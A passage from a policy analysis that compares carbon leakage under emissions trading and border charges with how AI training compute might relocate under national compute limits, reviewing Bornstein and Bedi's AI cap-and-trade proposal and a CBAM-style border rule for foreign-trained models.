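| Electricity trade between US states | Small but significant rise in coal power outside the limit |
| Transfers within companies | No significant effect overall, but shifts to unregulated sister firms in China's pilot systems |
| Investment | Significant increase outside the limit, in both the EU and China |

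Policy also explains some of the gap. During the years studied, the EU gave the most exposed industries most of their allowances for free. The measurements therefore show how much leaked under that protection, and are little help in predicting how much would leak without it.

### Financially constrained firms in California

A limit covering a single state should leak more easily, since companies can move work without crossing a national border. In *Real effects of climate policy*, Bartram, Hou and Kim (2022) studied California's emissions trading system using 2010 to 2015 data on 2,806 plants and 511 listed companies (figures from Fisher College of Business, *Cap-and-trade, but at what cost?*). Companies that had trouble raising money moved emissions and output from California to similar plants they owned in other states, while other companies didn't.

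According to an earlier version of the paper (Bartram, Hou and Kim, 2018), the constrained companies' total emissions rose, which means their leakage rate was above 100 per cent. The two groups probably differed because a company that can borrow can buy cleaner equipment, while one that can't has to find a cheaper place to produce. The plants that took on the work had spare capacity, so the companies didn't have to build anything first.

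### Free allocation

Governments can reduce leakage by giving companies some of their allowances free. They use two main methods, which Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, set out as formulas. Grandfathering gives a company a fraction of its past emissions:

allowances = past emissions × reduction factor

Benchmarking multiplies what the company makes by a standard emission rate for the product, usually that of an efficient plant:

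allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor

The assistance factor lets the government give more assistance to industries at greater risk of leakage. Suppose a steelworks makes 1 Mt of steel and emits 2 Mt of CO2. The government sets the reduction factor at 0.8, the benchmark at 1.6 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel and the assistance factor at 1. The company then considers moving half its production abroad.

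| | Makes 1 Mt of steel | Moves half abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions (Mt) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Grandfathered allowances (Mt) | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Surplus or shortfall | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| Benchmarked allowances (Mt) | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Surplus or shortfall | −0.4 | −0.2 |

With grandfathering, the company can leave and sell the allowances it no longer needs, whereas with benchmarking it loses free allowances in proportion to the steel it stops making. The EU uses benchmarks and adjusts free allowances to a two-year average of output when that average changes by more than 15 per cent.

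The main objection is that benchmarking subsidises production. Each extra tonne of steel brings the steelworks more free allowances, so steel stays cheap and builders have little reason to use less of it. Defenders reply that the steelworks still saves money by emitting less per tonne. They add that a higher price would achieve little if builders bought foreign steel instead, but their reply is convincing only for goods that are easy to import.

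### The EU's carbon border charge

The EU is gradually replacing free allocation with a charge on imports, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM). C2ES's *Border Carbon Adjustments* (2026) explains that such charges aim to make domestic and foreign producers pay the same for the carbon in their goods. CBAM covers cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity.

The charge began to apply on 1 January 2026, after a trial period in which importers only reported emissions. Importers won't pay for 2026 until 2027, when certificate sales begin in February and the first declarations are due in September. Because no payments have been made yet, it is too early to measure the effect on leakage.

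Suppose allowances cost €80 each, and a European and a foreign steelworks each emit 2 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel. With the benchmark above, full free allocation would cover 1.6 tonnes, and the European works would pay €32 for the other 0.4. The 2023 law cuts free allocation in these sectors by 2.5 per cent for 2026, which leaves 1.56 tonnes free and raises the cost to €35.20. The importer of the foreign steel owes the same. When free allocation ends in 2034, both will owe €160. If the foreign works has already paid €10 per tonne of CO2 at home, the importer can deduct €20.

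An importer without verified emissions data from the foreign plant must use a default value. The EU sets this value high for the same reason that the ETS substitutes a high reading when an instrument breaks. Importers that bring in no more than 50 tonnes of most covered goods a year are exempt, but the EU still expects the charge to cover about 99 per cent of the emissions.

Branger and Quirion found that a border charge lowered the forecast leakage rate by 6 percentage points when other assumptions stayed the same. Chen and colleagues estimated a reduction of about 8 points. They also estimated that free allocation linked to output lowered the rate by 6.5 points, but they had too few results to be sure this effect differed from zero.

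Critics call border charges protectionism because the charges move part of the cost of climate policy to countries that didn't adopt it. The models in Branger and Quirion's review support the claim that costs shift. Supporters answer that foreign producers pay no more than European ones, and that foreign governments can keep the money by pricing carbon themselves. But this is little help to a poor country whose factories can't yet afford verified measurements and have to accept the default emissions values.

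### What could move under a compute limit

No source discussed here estimates a leakage rate for training compute, so the following is inference. Suppose country A bans training runs above 5 × 10^25 operations and country B has no limit. Developer D had planned to perform 6 × 10^25 operations in A and 4 × 10^25 in B. It moves the whole run to the site in B, where the extra work takes another 88 days, so D gets the same model a few months late at most. A's total falls by 6 × 10^25 and B's rises by the same amount, so the leakage rate is 100 per cent.

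An average leakage rate could look reassuring even when a dangerous run has gone ahead elsewhere. Suppose ten developers in A each planned a run of 6 × 10^25. Nine shrink their runs to the limit, cutting 9 × 10^25 in total, and the tenth moves its run abroad. Compute falls by 15 × 10^25 in A and rises by 6 × 10^25 elsewhere, so the leakage rate is 40 per cent. When the limit applies to individual runs, it is more useful to know that one of the ten models still exceeds it.

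Work can also move to sites below the reporting size. Chen and colleagues cite modelling studies in which size thresholds push production towards unregulated and dirtier firms. How much compute would move this way depends on the threshold. An operator could practically split a large data centre into a few sites of 5,000 chips, but not into sites of 16 chips.

A limit on training could also push spending towards inference, the running of finished models. A developer that can't train a larger model can let a smaller one do more computing on each question, which often improves the answer. Inference can use a lot of compute. Bornstein and Bedi assume that OpenAI answers 2.5 billion prompts a day at about 8 × 10^14 operations each, which comes to 7.3 × 10^26 operations a year, over seven times the compute of D's original run. But the developer has to pay for the extra computing on every question,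 whereas it pays for training once. This would limit the shift for ordinary use, though perhaps not for a few valuable tasks.

### How quickly compute could move

New data centres are slow to build. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that the time from project approval to first operation is about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. Reaching full capacity takes roughly another year.

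They also modelled what affects the value of a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States over its lifetime:

| Change | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |

The model relies mostly on public data, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues call its conclusions tentative. Still, the ranking suggests that companies would accept a modest charge on compute more readily than a long wait for permission. It also fits reports that some developers in Germany are turning to Belgium because of the queue for grid connections.

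A developer that rents chips can move without waiting for construction. The World Bank's *Compute* describes computing as "highly tradable across borders" and reports that US exports of cloud computing and data storage grew by 23 per cent a year from 2006 to 2023. Those exports were only $8.3 billion in 2023, about 4 per cent of the revenue of the three big cloud providers, and the figure covers all kinds of cloud work. Distance slows the response to users, and privacy laws can keep some data at home. Training should be easier to move than inference, because distance hardly matters when no user is waiting for an answer.

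Moving would also cost little. At $2 per chip-hour, 50,000 H100s can perform 10^26 operations in 58.5 days for about $140 million. If chips abroad cost a quarter more, the developer would pay an extra $35 million, which may be much less than it expects to earn from the model.

The speed of leakage would depend on spare capacity, as with the plants outside California. If the United States acted alone and about a quarter of the world's 20 million frontier AI chips were elsewhere, a run of this size would need only 1 per cent of them. A developer could move within weeks if a cloud company had that many free. Otherwise, the developer would have to outbid other customers.

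In emissions models, the best remedy for leakage is wider membership. Chen and colleagues found that covering another 10 per cent of world emissions lowers the forecast leakage rate by nearly 5 percentage points, and they cite a study in which leakage through trade drops from 28 per cent to 3 per cent when China joins the EU's effort. For compute, the United States and China together might cover nine-tenths of the chips. The remaining tenth would be 2 million chips, still enough for 40 such runs at once. Broad membership would make a forbidden run harder to arrange, but preventing one would still depend on the countries outside refusing to host it.

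### Bornstein and Bedi's cap-and-trade proposal

Bornstein and Bedi have published the closest thing to an emissions trading system for compute. They want to save energy and help smaller companies compete with large ones, and they mention the safety of advanced AI only as a side benefit. Their system would limit the power companies use for inference each year. They leave out training because they fear a general cap would harm research.

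They coin the term "AI leakage" for companies that relocate to avoid paying for allowances, and propose free allocation to prevent it. They describe grandfathering but choose benchmarking. Output is the number of operations a company performs, and the benchmark is the power needed per operation. Dividing a company's allowances by its own power use per operation gives the number of operations it can perform:

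permitted operations = past operations × assistance factor × (benchmark ÷ company's power per operation)

With a benchmark of 3 watts per trillion operations a second and an assistance factor of 1, a company that performed 10^27 operations a year would get 95 megawatts of allowances. If its chips needed only 2 watts, it could perform 1.5 × 10^27 operations or sell the allowances it didn't use. If they needed 4 watts, it could perform only 7.5 × 10^26 operations without buying more allowances.

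Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall each year and reduce the total number of operations, but the formula doesn't guarantee that reduction. If the benchmark and the company's power use both halve, the company can perform as many operations as before. That suits an energy policy but wouldn't limit compute.

They also offer a proof that trading reduces computing. Each company weighs better performance against the cost of operations, and its best choice is:

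- without trading: operations = (k ÷ a)^(1/(k+1))
- with trading: operations = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

Here a is the cost of an operation, b is the price of the allowance for it, and k describes how quickly performance improves with more computing. With k = 1 and a and b both at 0.01, the company's choice falls from 10 units to about 7.1. A company with spare allowances also cuts back, because each operation uses up an allowance that it could have sold.

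The proof assumes a company's free allowances are fixed. But under the proposed benchmark, a company that performs more operations this year gets more free allowances later, which weakens its reason to cut back. The proof also assumes companies can't relocate, so it can't show whether free allocation would prevent AI leakage. A cap on inference alone would encourage companies to record inference as training.

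Free allocation would be hard to adapt to a cap on training compute. A steel benchmark works because a steelworks can make the same amount of steel while emitting less CO2. For a training cap, the government would need to define a unit of output other than operations. Using the capability of the finished model, the obvious candidate, would defeat the purpose of a safety rule because developers of more capable models would receive more compute.

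### A border rule for models trained abroad

A border rule modelled on CBAM, which Bornstein and Bedi don't propose, would apply the home country's limit to any model sold there, so training abroad would give a developer no advantage in that market. The EU AI Act already applies its compute threshold to foreign models on the EU market, although exceeding it brings duties rather than a ban. The comparison below is an inference.

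| | Imported steel | Model trained abroad |
|---|---|---|
| What crosses the border | A shipment that customs can weigh | A file, or only the model's answers |
| What the authority must know | Emissions per tonne at one plant | All operations in the run, at every site, plus those behind bought data |
| When the figure becomes final | When the steel leaves the plant | Never, if the developer keeps training the model |
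| If records are missing | High default and a larger charge | High default and possibly a refusal |

The authority would also need to confirm that the model on sale is the one the developer declared, since a developer could submit the records of a smaller model.

A default would be hard to set. Suppose a foreign company publishes a model with 500 billion parameters and no training records. Inspectors can count the parameters but not the training tokens. By the 6ND formula, 10 trillion tokens would mean 3 × 10^25 operations and 40 trillion would mean 1.2 × 10^26. If the limit were 10^26, a cautious authority would have to refuse the model even though it might be well within the limit. If the company offered only the model's answers, the authority wouldn't know the number of parameters either.

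Companies could also sort their products by market. A steelmaker with one clean plant and one dirty plant can send the clean steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, without changing its emissions. A developer could likewise sell a small model in the regulated country and a large one everywhere else. It could use the large model to train the small one, and the authority would miss this unless it counted the large model's compute.

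A border rule is most useful against companies that want to sell openly to businesses in a large market, because those customers and their cloud providers can check that a model is approved. It is much weaker against a model whose weights anyone can download. It doesn't reach a developer abroad that keeps its model for internal use, even though that model could still be used for a cyberattack on the country that imposed the rule.
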